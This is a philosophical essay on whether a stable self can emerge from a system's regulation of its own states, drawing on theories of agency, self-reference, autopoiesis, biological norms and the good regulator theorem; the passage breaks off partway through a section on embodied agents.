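# Can a Stable Self Emerge from a System's Regulation of Its Own States?

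## The question and the concepts it uses

In self-regulation, a system uses feedback to change its own states, bringing them to some standard or keeping them near it. A body that sweats when it overheats regulates itself, and so does a student who notices that she has stopped following a lecture and makes herself concentrate. Some philosophers and cognitive scientists think that a self emerges when a system monitors, evaluates and corrects its own states for long enough.

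On a rival explanation, a system first represents itself and then uses that representation to govern itself. The psychologist Chris Frith once defended a view of this type about action. As the philosopher Joëlle Proust (2003) summarises it in *Thinking of oneself as the same*, to act on an intention she has formed herself, and not merely on a prompt from outside, a person must be able to attribute the intention to herself. For that she needs a theory of mind, an understanding that people have beliefs and intentions. Proust's own account reverses this order. "No self is presupposed before the reflexive intervention of revision gets into play," she writes, where revision means a person's reworking of her own beliefs, desires and plans.

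Adults both regulate and represent themselves, and each activity contributes to the other. Theorists disagree about which one they can assume when explaining the other. The answer affects what researchers should find in animals and small children. If self-representation comes first, those with no idea of themselves cannot control their own thinking, even if their behaviour suggests they can. Proust also distinguishes what a self consists in from how someone gets access to the self she is, and a theory could explain one but not the other.

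### What the word "self" refers to

In *Personal Identity and the Self*, Madden (2024) describes the use of the noun "self" as "anarchic". It can mean the thing that one is, one's character, an imagined controller inside one's head, or one's idea of oneself. Four senses matter for theories of self-regulation.

A self may be an organism with a boundary between it and its surroundings. Theorists of autopoiesis want to explain this kind of self. Autopoiesis is the organisation of a system that continually produces its own components and boundary. Newen (2018), in *The Embodied Self, the Pattern Theory of Self, and the Predictive Mind*, also starts from the organism, but counts it as a self only once it represents itself "as itself".

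The word "self" can also refer to the subject of a present experience, whoever feels this pain or hears this noise now. Gallagher, in *Philosophical conceptions of the self* (2000), calls this the minimal self and describes it as not extended in time. Philosophers who believe in pre-reflective self-awareness, an awareness of oneself that is part of every experience and comes before any reflection on it, are talking about this self. Those who appeal to self-models, internal models that a system uses to predict and control its own body and states, often hope to explain the minimal self too.

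Being the agent of an action involves more than being the subject of an experience. Someone pushed from behind feels her body move, so she has what Gallagher calls a sense of ownership, but she does not feel that she caused the movement, so she lacks a sense of agency. Theories of control loops and self-models deal mainly with the agent. Theories of metacognition, the monitoring and control of one's own cognitive states, extend the idea of agency from physical acts, such as moving an arm, to mental ones, such as remembering a name.

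The final concept is the person who lasts through time. John Locke's definition of a person, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Consciousness* (2017), requires a being that can consider itself as itself, "the same thinking thing in different times and places". Proust's theory of revision and most theories of how someone comes to have values of her own are about persons.

Explaining one of these does not explain the next. Proust makes this point against much of the work on agency. In her view, that work explains how someone tells "I willfully broke the vase" from "I was pushed and broke the vase". A person could make that distinction at every moment and still have no grasp of herself as the one who broke another vase last year.

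### How a control loop works

All the mechanisms that follow build on the control loop or can be compared with it. Suppose a heating system has a target of 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The controller issues a command that starts the boiler. A basic thermostat then does nothing until the room reaches the target. A more elaborate one also makes a prediction. It has a stored estimate that the room warms by one degree every ten minutes, so it predicts 20 degrees in half an hour. After half an hour, the sensor supplies feedback, a reading of 19. The controller compares the reading with the prediction, and the room is one degree colder than predicted. It then makes two corrections, keeping the boiler on and changing its estimate from ten minutes per degree to fifteen.

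Proust groups these steps into two phases. During control, the system issues a command based on a simulation of what the command should achieve, and during monitoring, it gathers feedback and compares it with the simulated result. She also uses an older distinction between "error-control", in which the system waits for feedback and reacts to it, and "cause-control", in which it works from the expected effects of its own commands. The basic thermostat has only error-control.

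The difference matters for the sense of agency. In the model of movement Gallagher describes, the brain keeps a copy of each motor command and uses it to predict where the limb will go. It compares this prediction with the intention before any sensation comes back from the limb, then makes a later comparison using the sensations themselves. Gallagher proposes that a match in the early comparison gives a person the sense that she is causing the movement, while a match in the later one gives her the sense that the movement is hers. Some evidence comes from people with schizophrenia who feel that others control their bodies or put thoughts into their minds. They have trouble with the early comparison but can still correct their movements by feedback. This fits the model for movement, but extending the model to thoughts is more speculative, and Gallagher leaves open whether the extension is adequate.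 Proust adds that such models explain how someone attributes an action to herself but are not meant to explain how she came to represent herself at all.

Suppose a woman snaps at her colleagues when they interrupt her, and she wants to become less irritable. Proust counts such projects as mental actions, which are deliberate changes to one's own mental states, just as training for tennis is a deliberate change to one's body. The woman's target is to stay civil and fairly calm when interrupted. Her command to herself is to wait a few seconds before answering, and she predicts that the anger will have passed by then. Her feedback includes sensations in her jaw, her tone of voice and the colleague's face. At the end of the week, she compares the results with her target and her prediction. Her answers were civil, but she stayed angry for an hour after each one, which she had not expected. She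 can correct for this by changing her method, such as by keeping her door shut in the mornings, or by changing her target, if she decides that two of the interruptions were rude and some anger was justified.

One round of this loop takes a week, and the whole project may take years. Proust allows for this, noting that someone who decides to become a philosopher may wait a long time for the first sign of whether she can become one.

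### Four requirements

The woman and the heating system go through the same steps, but hardly anyone would say that the heating system has a self. Four requirements for judging each proposed mechanism follow from what it lacks.

A thermostat has no boundary of its own. It changes the temperature of a room, which is not a state of the thermostat, so strictly it does not regulate itself. If an engineer counts the house, boiler and sensor as one system, that system does regulate itself, but the engineer chose its boundary and could have chosen another. A self should have limits that do not depend on an observer's convenience. Locke thought that concern and feeling fix these limits. In a passage quoted in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on self-consciousness, he counts limbs as parts of a person because the person feels them and cares about them, and says that a hand stops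 being a part once it has been cut off.

The heating system also has no norms of its own. A norm is a standard by which a state or an action counts as going well or badly. The householder chose 20 degrees, and if the dial slips to 30, that is a problem only for the householder. The woman's standard of civility may be her own in a way that the 20-degree setting is not the thermostat's. But it may not be, if she adopted it without thought from a manager who likes quiet staff. A theory of the self has to explain what makes a standard someone's own. Locke saw that this matters, since he called "person" a forensic term, one that people use to assign actions and the merit or blame for them.

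The access requirement is that the system be aware of itself as itself. The woman can think "I was short with him again", but the thermostat has no state that corresponds to that thought. This requirement is the hardest to state exactly, and the next part of this section discusses it.

A person's properties can change while she remains the same individual. If the woman succeeds, in two years she will have a different temperament but still be the individual who set out to acquire it. Proust calls this kind of identity "ipseity". A stable self, then, is one that persists as it corrects itself, so a theory of it must allow her temper to change.

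A mechanism may meet some of the requirements and not others. A bacterium plausibly has a boundary without thinking about itself. Locke's definition of a person mentions access and sameness but not the other two.

### Metarepresentation and first-person thought

When the woman notices that her jaw is tight, she represents a state of her body. When she thinks "I am getting angry", she represents a mental state as a mental state, which philosophers call metarepresentation. The standard example is "I believe that it is raining", which is about a belief and not only about the weather. She may also sense her temper rising and slow down without classifying what she senses as anger, or as a state of mind at all. This case falls between the other two, and it is less clear whether it counts as metarepresentation.

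Whether that counts as metacognition depends on what metacognition requires. According to Langland-Hassan's *Unwitting Self-Awareness?*, Josef Perner and Peter Carruthers hold that it requires concepts of mental states, a claim that Proust rejects. She accepts that metarepresentation requires concepts, including a concept of oneself. But Proust (2019) objects to including metarepresentation in the definition of metacognition, because that would settle by definition a question that researchers should investigate.

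A person can have a representation of herself without knowing that it is about her. In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical*, the philosopher John Perry (1979) describes following a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack. When he realised that he was that shopper, he stopped and rearranged the sack in his cart. He had already believed that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, and that belief was true and about him. But only the new belief, "I am making a mess", explains why he stopped. The belief "John Perry is making a mess" would not explain it unless he also believed that he was John Perry.

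Hector-Neri Castañeda had already marked this difference with a starred pronoun, "he*", which stands for "he himself". As the Dictionary of Modern American Philosophers' *Castañeda, Hector-Neri* explains, "John believes that he* is rich" means that John would say "I am rich". "John believes that John is rich" is a weaker report, since John may have read about a rich man called John without realising that he was that man. Proust writes "I*" for the corresponding first-person use, in which the thinker recognises that the one who believes and the one whom the belief is about are the same. She contrasts this with a computer that displays "I need help" and later "I found three answers to your query". Both messages contain the word "I" and concern the same machine, but nothing in the machine links them as messages about itself. To meet the requirement of access, a system needs this strong form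 of self-reference, also called first-person (de se) thought.

Some philosophers, including Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever, doubt that "I" is special. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, they argue that explanations of action are sensitive to the choice of words in general, so Perry's case reveals nothing peculiar to the first person. Even if they are right, the shopper has different beliefs before and after his discovery, and a theory of the self still has to explain how anyone moves from the first belief to the second. The irritable woman could likewise hear of an anonymous complaint about someone on the third floor who snaps at people, agree that this person ought to change, and do nothing, without realizing that she is that person.

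Perry thinks that much behaviour does not require an inner "I". In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022) he describes seeing a waiter put a full mug of beer on the table. Perry learns that there is a beer in front of him, and he reaches out and drinks. His perception carries information about him, and his action affects him, only because of where his eyes and arms are, so he needs no mental word for himself. This suggests that a system could regulate its own states before it can represent itself, but it does not show how such a system would come to have a thought like "I am making a mess".

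### What "emerge" means here

If a self emerges from regulation, it depends on the system's parts and what they do. Proust says that the self will "stop developing, or decay" if the process of revision is interrupted or reduced. Emergence also means that none of the inputs is already a self. An eddy in a stream is a fair comparison. It needs water, a current and an obstacle, none of which is an eddy, and it disappears when the current stops. Emergence here does not imply a new force or substance, or something that nobody could have predicted from the parts.

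It is less clear what is supposed to emerge. The abstract of *Thinking of oneself as the same* calls the self a "dynamic representation emerging out of a higher level control system", while in the paper itself Proust calls a person a system of dispositions. A representation of a system differs from the system itself. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger holds that the brain produces a self-model, but that there is no self for it to represent. Newen replies that someone who says "I am hungry" cannot be talking about her self-model, because the content of a model cannot be hungry; she must mean the living, embodied being that has the model. This reply shows that a self and a self-model are distinct. But Newen takes the organism as given, so the reply is no evidence that regulation produces a self. A mechanism that yields only a self-model explains, at most, how a system comes to represent itself.

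One objection applies to every mechanism and so threatens the whole approach. The objection is that a system can monitor and correct its states as its own only if it can already tell that they belong to it, which requires it to represent itself. Regulation would then depend on the self it was supposed to produce.

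## How a living system produces and maintains its own identity

A cell can mend a hole in its membrane without first recognising the membrane as its own, so living things are a natural place to look for regulation that comes before self-representation. According to the theory of autopoiesis, the processes that maintain a cell also make it a separate thing.

### Self-production

In *Patterns of Life*, the biologist Francisco Varela (1997) treats a living cell as a network of processes that build up and break down chemical components. Such a network is autopoietic if its components continuously regenerate the network that produces them and make the system a distinct unit in the space where it exists. In a bacterium, enzymes help make the molecules of the membrane, and the membrane holds the enzymes close enough together to keep working. A car factory is not autopoietic because it produces cars,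 and someone else has to build and repair the factory.

Randall Beer notes in *A Factory that Makes Itself* that scientists usually define life by its material ingredients or by a list of characteristics such as metabolism, growth and self-replication, but Varela does neither. He names no particular molecule, so his definition could apply to life on other planets or to something that people build. A sterile animal such as a mule is still alive, and Varela leaves reproduction out of his definition because he argues that a thing must exist as a unit before it can reproduce.

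Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* that the paradoxes of self-production, such as a system having to exist before it exists, disappear once the description includes time. A bacterium's current membrane makes possible the reactions that will later replace parts of it, so no stage has to produce itself. This explains how an existing cell continues but doesn't explain how the first cell began.

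Varela sums up his view of organisms in two propositions. The first is that an organism is a process that constitutes an identity, in the sense of holding together as a unit rather than in any psychological sense. It does so through "operational closure", which means that its processes depend on one another in a circle whose main effect is to keep the circle going. An operationally closed cell still takes in food and gets rid of waste, so it is not isolated. The second proposition is that this identity provides the point of reference for the organism's dealings with its surroundings, so that only some things matter to it.

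### A boundary that nobody maintains

Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, used a computer simulation to test whether something far simpler than a bacterium could meet the definition. As Varela later described it, particles of substrate, the raw material, and a few catalysts moved at random on a two-dimensional grid. Catalysts helped turn substrate into monomers, which could bond into chains and which decayed after a time. Chains let substrate through easily, monomers only rarely, and catalysts not at all.

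Under these rules, a chain formed and closed into a loop. A catalyst inside such a loop cannot leave. Substrate drifts in, the catalyst turns it into monomers, and the monomers pile up because few escape. When a piece of the loop decays and leaves a gap, monomers that the loop has kept inside can bond into the gap and repair it.

Each particle follows rules about its immediate neighbourhood, and nothing in the program represents the loop, checks it for gaps or issues a command to mend it. In the heating system of the previous section, by contrast, one component compares a reading with a target. The loop is also relevant to the requirement of a boundary, because it determines which particles can go where, whether or not anyone is observing. The boundary of the heating system depends on whether an engineer decides to count the house as part of it.

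The simulation is only a partial example of self-production, because the programmers chose diffusion and decay rates at which repair was possible. Also, none of the rules produces a catalyst, so the network does not regenerate everything it needs. Varela thinks that simulations can help a theory of life but cannot recreate a living thing. He points to chemical experiments by Pier Luigi Luisi's group, which made tiny droplets with a watery core. A reaction in the core produces surfactant, the soap-like substance that forms the droplet's boundary.

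### The organism's point of view

Varela illustrates his proposition about what matters to an organism with a bacterium swimming up a sucrose gradient, towards water with more sugar. A scientist can describe the effects of sucrose on the membrane, the thickness of the fluid and the beat of the flagella, the whip-like threads that drive the cell, without mentioning food. Sucrose is food only in relation to a bacterium that uses it to stay in existence. If the bacterium disappeared, the sugar and the gradient would remain, but there would be no organism for them to benefit.

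Varela therefore distinguishes an organism's environment, as an observer describes it, from its "world", meaning what has significance for the organism. He calls the activity that brings forth this world cognitive, even in a single cell, and believes that it explains how intentionality, the mind's directedness at things, arises in nature. The example does not support so large a claim. Unlike a glass bead, the bacterium is alive, and sucrose affects whether it stays alive. But it does not follow that the bacterium takes the sugar to be anything at all.

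Since no component is in charge, Varela describes organisms as made up of "selfless selves". In *On the naturalisation of teleology*, García-Valdecasas (2021) explains Varela's term "virtual self" as a coherence that emerges from separate local components with no centre. No part of a cell is its self, yet the cell as a whole acts on its surroundings. Animals also have what Varela calls a cognitive self. Their movements change what they sense, and what they sense changes how they move, with a network of neurons linking the two. This loop makes the animal a unit of perception and movement. Unlike the cellular self, the cognitive self is not bounded by a membrane.

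Varela sometimes makes the virtual self sound like an illusion. He writes that many simple agents can produce "what appears to an observer a purposeful and integrated whole", and he quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks as saying that a robot's coherent behaviour emerges in the eye of the observer. If that were true of cells, their unity would be no more real than that of the heating system. The case for a cell's unity is stronger than Varela's wording suggests, because the cell's membrane affects the reactions that produce it. It is harder to say what plays the membrane's role for the cognitive self.

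### From self-production to adaptivity

By Varela's definition, a network either continues to produce itself or does not. The only norm that follows is to stay in existence. A system meets that norm completely until it dies, so by this standard a starving bacterium is doing as well as a well-fed one.

In *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency* (2005), the cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo argued that an organism that could only absorb disturbances until one destroyed it would have no reason to prefer one survivable state to another. To do better, it must in some way register how close it is to the boundary of viability, beyond which it cannot survive. Di Paolo calls the capacity it needs adaptivity. When the states of an adaptive system come near enough to that boundary, the system distinguishes tendencies that lead towards it from those that lead away, and acts to weaken or reverse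 the dangerous ones.

*Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency* (Barandiaran and Egbert, 2013) illustrates the difference between tolerating heat and adapting to it with an imagined cell whose chemical reactions speed up as it warms. Above 57°C, waste builds up faster than the cell can release it, and the cell bursts. A cell that merely tolerates heat is as well off at 56°C as at 30°C. An adaptive cell at 56°C and warming would act, for example by swimming to cooler water. The 57°C limit comes from the cell's own chemistry, since different reactions would have a different limit.

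Barandiaran and Egbert find Di Paolo's definition hard to quantify because it does not specify how near to the boundary is near enough, or how to calculate a tendency. They also criticize earlier models for either taking the limits of viability as given and studying behaviour, or deriving the limits from metabolism and ignoring behaviour. Their own model includes both metabolism and behaviour.

### A metabolism that can do better or worse

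The model reduces metabolism to two quantities. *A* is the concentration of all the chemicals in the metabolic network taken together, and *F* is the concentration of the food and energy that they need. Two units of *A* can combine with one of *F* to make three of *A*, so *A* helps to produce more of itself. The reaction can also run backwards, and *A* steadily decays into waste. With the constants that Barandiaran and Egbert chose, *A* changes over time at this rate:

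d*A*/d*t* = 0.5*FA*² − 0.075*A*³ − *A*

The terms on the right stand for production, the backward reaction and decay, in that order. When *F* stays at 1.4 and *A* is 3, production adds 6.3 and the other two processes remove about 5.0, so the metabolism grows. If *A* is instead 1.5, production adds about 1.6 and the other two remove about 1.8, so the metabolism shrinks. If *A* starts above about 1.76, it settles at 7.57, and if it starts below that, it falls to zero and the cell dies. When *F* stays below about 1.09, the cell dies whatever the value of *A*.

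Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the states of a living cell into three regions:

| Region | What happens to the cell |
|---|---|
| Viable | It stays alive if its surroundings do not change. |
| Precarious | It is alive but will die unless its surroundings improve. |
| Terminal | It is alive for now, but no change in its surroundings can save it. |

A cell with *A* at 3 and *F* at 1 is in the precarious region. It recovers if it reaches water where *F* is 1.4 before *A* has dropped to 1.76. If it arrives later, with *A* at 1.5, an *F* of 1.4 is too low, though 2 would be enough. Eventually it may enter the terminal region, for instance because food cannot pass through the membrane fast enough to offset the decay.

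Norms now come in degrees, because each precarious state has a smallest steady increase in food that would bring the cell back to viability in time. Barandiaran and Egbert call the pattern of these required increases the normative field. The required increase is small for a cell with plenty of *A* and large for one that has almost run out. The metabolism establishes these norms in the sense that its dynamics determine where the thresholds lie. The modellers chose the constants, but they did not choose 1.76 as a target the way the householder chose 20 degrees.

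Following a norm is a separate matter, and to model it Barandiaran and Egbert gave the cell the ability to move. The cell swims in a straight line while its sensor, which makes small random errors, detects a rising food concentration, and turns in a random direction when the sensor detects a falling one. The bacterium *Escherichia coli* moves in much the same way. Behaviour counts as norm-following if its effect on *F* correlates positively with the normative field, which here means that the behaviour brings the cell more food when the cell needs more.

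Barandiaran and Egbert released three cells at different distances from the richest spot. One died, although it was heading the right way near the end. Another started in the precarious region, wandered off course, reached viability, slipped out again and finally returned. They think it is reasonable to say that this cell made mistakes, whereas nobody would say that a planet had failed to follow its orbit. In a simpler version, the cell always swims straight up the gradient. This let them divide the precarious states into an "adaptive" region, where swimming saves the cell, and a "futile" region, where it dies anyway. A cell in the futile region can follow the norm faithfully and still die.

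Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge a weakness in the model. The swimming mechanism responds only to *F*, and it works because more food always happens to be good for this metabolism. If too much food were poisonous, the cell would still swim toward it and die. They call such a system "blind" to its own norms. The norms belong to the cell, but the modellers matched its steering to them. In real bacteria, natural selection may have produced this match.

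They suggest making the swimming depend on *A*, so that the state of the metabolism changes what the cell does. They cite experiments showing that many species of bacteria adjust their swimming to their metabolism. This is closer to self-regulation as the term applies to the irritable woman, because the feedback concerns the system's own condition and not just its surroundings.

Barandiaran and Egbert put the model's metabolism inside a ready-made body, however, so the model does not show a system making its own boundary. They also accept that a single self-amplifying reaction is not enough for biological individuality. The 1974 simulation has a boundary that repairs itself, but no behaviour that could go better or worse.

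### Do whirlpools and chemical reactions qualify?

A whirlpool also keeps itself going for a while, but few people would say it has a self. Barandiaran and Moreno (2008), in *Adaptivity*, accept that whirlpools, hurricanes and some chemical reactions produce a minimal identity of their own. In each, a large-scale pattern helps hold together the small-scale movements that make it up. But a whirlpool depends on conditions it does nothing to maintain, such as the flow of the river. A living cell controls some of the conditions for its own existence, for example by pumping particular chemicals through its membrane.

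García-Valdecasas develops the point with the example of autocatalysis, in which molecules speed up one another's production. Molecule A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. This set produces and regenerates itself, and lacks only a membrane to contain it. Varela insists that life depends on the process and not on the materials, so García-Valdecasas considers it arbitrary to exclude the set for that reason. He thinks that even snow crystals might qualify.

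This is not a strong argument against Varela's own definition. A membrane can be made of any material, but the definition requires the components to make the system a distinct unit, which is a matter of organisation. In a pond, the three kinds of molecule would drift apart, and any line between one set and the next would be arbitrary. In a test tube, the chemist has supplied the boundary. A snow crystal is an even weaker case because it does not make its own water molecules.

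The argument is a stronger objection to theories that no longer rely on the membrane. The best known is the organisational account of Alvaro Moreno, Matteo Mossio and their colleagues, which defines a living system by "closure of constraints". A constraint is a structure that channels a process without being changed by it on the same timescale, as blood vessels channel blood and enzymes steer reactions. Constraints achieve closure when each depends on others for its existence, so that they maintain one another. Molecules A, B and C seem to meet this definition, since each is a catalyst and helps to produce another.

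Closure is present in many simple systems that nobody would consider alive, a problem the philosopher Justin Garson calls the "liberality objection". Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, require a system to have closure and also parts that contribute to its maintenance in different ways. This excludes the whirlpool, which has no such parts, but may not exclude the three molecules, because each catalyses a different reaction. *Closure of constraints as a theoretical model* instead treats closure as a model that theorists have deliberately made very general. On that reading, the model can be expected to fit some non-living things, but then fitting it cannot be enough for having a self. This leaves open whether something non-living could meet the stricter conditions.

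### Who benefits?

A norm of survival seems to presuppose someone for whom survival is good. García-Valdecasas argues that organisational theorists never establish that such a beneficiary exists. They show that a system exists because of what it does, but this is true of many things without interests. In his view, a set of mutually supporting constraints becomes an individual only if a higher-order constraint unifies the set and works against its dissolution. He instead favours teleodynamics, in which several self-organising processes are linked so that each prevents the others from using up the conditions they depend on.

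Mossio and Bich (2014) start from the idea that a biological system determines itself, because its activity helps maintain the conditions under which it can exist. Its goal and its existence are then "one and the same thing". The organism needs no separate beneficiary, since its activity keeps the organism itself going. García-Valdecasas would say that this assumes what it has to prove, which is that an organism is better off for being kept in existence.

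More recently, organisational theorists have added something similar to his higher-order constraint. Bich (2024), in *Organisational teleology 2.0*, considers closure too narrow a basis for explaining purposeful behaviour and turns instead to regulatory control. As *With Kant, Beyond Kant* explains this version of the theory, some parts of an organism work fairly independently of its basic metabolism. They respond to particular changes inside or outside the organism by switching the metabolism from one mode to another, such as when a different food becomes available. This lets the organism pursue its goals, not merely have them, and provides a mechanism for adaptivity. But a regulator can switch a system between modes whether or not anyone benefits, so regulatory control helps answer the question of unity more than the question of benefit.

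Organisational theorists argue that an organism ought to behave in a certain way because otherwise it would cease to exist. In *Organizational normativity and teleology*, Corti (2023) examines several readings of this argument and finds that none establishes a link between organisation and norms. He suggests that it might be better to introduce biological norms by stipulation. The theorists' inference does seem doubtful, since a fire will go out without more wood, but it doesn't follow that the fire ought to have more.

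Barandiaran and Egbert anticipate this worry, which goes back to David Hume's doubts about deriving an "ought" from an "is". They reply, following Immanuel Kant, that norms come from the conditions that make it possible for a thing to exist at all. This establishes a conditional norm, that the cell must get more food if it is to continue, but not that the cell should continue. Unlike a thermostat, which is unharmed when its dial slips to 30 degrees, a cell that falls short of its norm for long enough ceases to exist. The norm is tied to the cell's existence, and nobody has to set it. I would call it the cell's own norm only in this limited sense.

 

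The main rival theory is that norms come from evolution. According to the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a heart is supposed to pump blood because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for pumping it. These norms do not depend on an observer either, but they come from the history of a lineage rather than from what the individual does. If Millikan is right, an organism's norms are no evidence that a self emerges from self-regulation. Barandiaran and Egbert reverse this explanation, arguing that selection could favour a trait only because it already benefited the organisms that had it.

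### Remaining the same through change

In Varela's account, a cell remains the same cell over time because its autopoietic organisation stays the same for as long as it exists, even though its matter is always changing. This works well for a bacterium between divisions, but less well for a tadpole, which loses its gills and tail and becomes a frog with lungs and legs. The tadpole and the frog are both autopoietic, but so is every other living thing, and the tadpole's particular arrangement of parts and functions has not lasted.

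*With Kant, Beyond Kant* discusses a proposal by James DiFrisco and Mossio to replace persistence with continuity. On their view, the tadpole and the frog are the same organism because an unbroken causal process connects one form of organisation to the next, even if no single structure or function survives. At each stage, the tadpole's goal is to maintain itself as it then is, not to become a frog, and its regulatory system brings about the change to the next stage.

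Continuity is a better fit for a self that changes as it corrects itself, but on its own it counts too many things as the same individual. When a bacterium divides, an unbroken process connects it to both daughter cells. It cannot be identical to both, so the theory needs a further rule for division. A frog also does not know that it was once a tadpole, so its sameness over time is not the kind that Locke requires of a person.

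### Access to oneself, and values other than survival

Abramsky and colleagues distinguish two meanings of the claim that living things refer to themselves. It can mean that living things contain an internal model of themselves, or that their operations maintain and modify the organisation that produces those operations. Closure provides only the second, circular kind of self-reference, because a process can act on the system that carries it out without any part of that system representing the system.

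Even a bacterium that adjusts its swimming to its own metabolism does not have access to itself as itself. Its behaviour depends on *A*, which is a condition of that bacterium, but the mechanism works without identifying whose metabolism it is, because it is connected to only one. As with Perry and his mug of beer, the bacterium's movements serve it without an inner "I", and nothing in it corresponds to Perry's discovery in the supermarket. The bacterium does suggest that a system can correct its own states without identifying them as its own, at least when its wiring prevents a mix-up with another system's states.

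Survival is also too narrow a standard for many selves. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns and dies. Some organisational theorists account for reproduction by extending closure across generations, but that does not account for a hunger striker prepared to die for a political cause. Every day without food takes her further from where she ought to be by the standard of the normative field. She may agree that she is starving and still think eating would be a failure.

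One response is to look for self-maintaining patterns in behaviour as well as in metabolism. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, locate norms in how an agent's goals and its learned patterns of perceiving and moving depend on one another. An agent fails when these are not coordinated. In their main example, a baby who has repeatedly found a toy in one place may keep reaching there after watching someone hide it in another. This error does not threaten the baby's survival, but the reaching does not fit its goal of getting the toy.

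Norms of this kind can conflict with survival. A smoking habit maintains itself, since each cigarette makes the next more likely, but it harms the smoker's body. A theory with several levels of self-maintenance can describe this conflict, while autopoiesis alone cannot. But the habit persists whether the smoker approves of it or wishes she could stop, so maintaining itself does not make it one of her values.

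## Whether a system that regulates itself must model itself

A bacterium that adjusts its swimming to its own metabolism seems to regulate itself without representing itself. A theorem in Conant and Ashby's *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (1970) appears to rule this out. They argued that a regulator that is as successful and as simple as possible has to be a model of the system it regulates. By the same reasoning, a system that regulates itself ought to be a model of itself. Self-representation would then be present from the start, so it could hardly emerge from regulation later. Whether this follows depends on what they meant by "model".

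### What Conant and Ashby proved

Roger Conant and Ross Ashby worked in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. They wanted to prove that controlling a system requires modelling it. Engineers in 1970 often modelled a system before trying to control it, but they regarded this as one method among many.

In their set-up, disturbances act on a system and a regulator responds. The state of the system and the regulator's response together determine an outcome by a fixed rule. Take a greenhouse whose regulator can switch on a heater, do nothing, open a vent or run a fan. Each kind of weather puts the greenhouse into a different state, and the last four columns show the temperature that results from each response:

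| Weather | State of the greenhouse | Heater | No action | Vent | Fan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frost | Losing heat | 20°C | 10°C | 5°C | 5°C |
| Cloud | Steady | 30°C | 20°C | 15°C | 15°C |
| Sun | Gaining heat | 40°C | 30°C | 20°C | 20°C |

Conant and Ashby count regulation as successful when the outcomes vary as little as possible. They measure the variation by entropy:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log p(z)

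Here Z is the set of outcomes and p(z) is the probability of outcome z. If the outcome is always the same, the entropy is zero. Suppose frost, cloud and sun are equally likely. A regulator that never acts produces 10, 20 and 30 degrees equally often, which gives an entropy of about 1.58 bits. A regulator that heats in frost, does nothing under cloud and opens the vent in sun always produces 20 degrees, so its entropy is zero.

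A regulator is optimal if no other achieves a lower H(Z). According to the theorem, the simplest optimal regulator chooses its responses by a mapping *h* from *S*, the states of the system, to *R*, the regulator's responses, so that each state has exactly one response. In the greenhouse, the regulator uses the heater when the greenhouse is losing heat, does nothing when the temperature is steady, and uses the vent when the greenhouse is gaining heat. A mapping with the fan in place of the vent would work equally well.

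The proof starts with a regulator whose responses in some state lead to different outcomes. Suppose that in sunshine it runs the fan half the time and does nothing the other half. Across all kinds of weather, the greenhouse is then at 20 degrees five times out of six and at 30 degrees one time out of six, which gives an entropy of 0.65 bits. Moving probability from the rarer outcome to the more common one always lowers the entropy, and here running the fan every time lowers it to zero, so the regulator was not optimal. An optimal regulator may still use several responses in one state, but only if they all lead to the same outcome. Dropping all but one of them doesn't change the outcomes, and it leaves a mapping from states to responses.

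A regulator that chooses between the vent and the fan by tossing a coin is therefore optimal, though no mapping describes its behavior. Conant and Ashby accept this and call such regulators unnecessarily complex, so the title of their paper claims more than the theorem proves. The proof also assumes that the probabilities of the system's states stay fixed. If they change slowly, the mapping has to change with them.

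Entropy is a weak standard of success, because a regulator that held the greenhouse at 60 degrees in all weather would also achieve zero entropy, even though the plants would die. The theorem gives no reason to prefer one steady outcome to another, so it cannot be the source of a system's own norms.

### Why the mapping is not a self-representation

Wentworth's blog post *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021) calls the 1970 paper's notion of a model "rather silly". People who model a greenhouse usually reconstruct its structure from partial information to work out what it would do in new conditions. The mapping *h* only specifies which switch to use when. Even a regulator that copies the system's state straight into its output would count as a model, however complicated the system. The proof also lets the regulator observe the system's state perfectly, so it has nothing to reconstruct.

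The mapping also runs from the states of one thing to the actions of another. Conant and Ashby define *S* as the events in the rest of the system, outside the regulator. If the regulator is part of an animal, *S* can include the animal's temperature and blood sugar, and *h* pairs these with shivering or eating. A bacterium that turns more often when its metabolism is slow has such a mapping too. But self-representation requires a state inside the bacterium with content about the bacterium, and a mapping need not be such a state. It is a relation that an observer can find between two sets of events. Conant and Ashby concluded that the brain must model its environment, and did not claim that the mapping must be a self-representation.

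The blog post does identify conditions under which a regulator has to store a model. Suppose a controller reads the weather instruments in the evening but learns only at midnight which crop is in the greenhouse, and so which temperature to aim for. It must store as little information from the evening as it can while still making the best possible decision at midnight. Suppose also that for any two different forecasts, the best decision would differ for at least one crop. The controller then has to distinguish every forecast from every other and store nothing else. What it stores has to correspond exactly to the probabilities of the system's states, given the evening's readings.

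The same reasoning can apply to an animal's body instead of a greenhouse. An animal comes close to meeting these conditions if it has to carry information about its energy reserves from one hour to the next, before it knows whether it will need to flee, fight or sleep. It would then store information about its body and not just react to it. This is a reason to expect self-models in animals with varied lives and limited memory, though real animals rarely make the best possible decision. But it doesn't give us grounds to expect that the animal takes the stored information to be about itself.

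### The theorem for embodied agents

Researchers in artificial life have built many simple agents that do their tasks with no apparent model. To account for such cases, *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) starts from different definitions of both regulation and model.

Virgo and colleagues describe an agent and an environment that affect each other in discrete steps, without randomness. At each step the agent's state determines its action. The action and the environment's state determine the environment's next state and what the agent senses, and the agent's state changes in response. An observer then specifies a "good set" of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if the good set contains at least one group of combinations that agent and environment never leave once they are in it. They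 call this group a regulating set.

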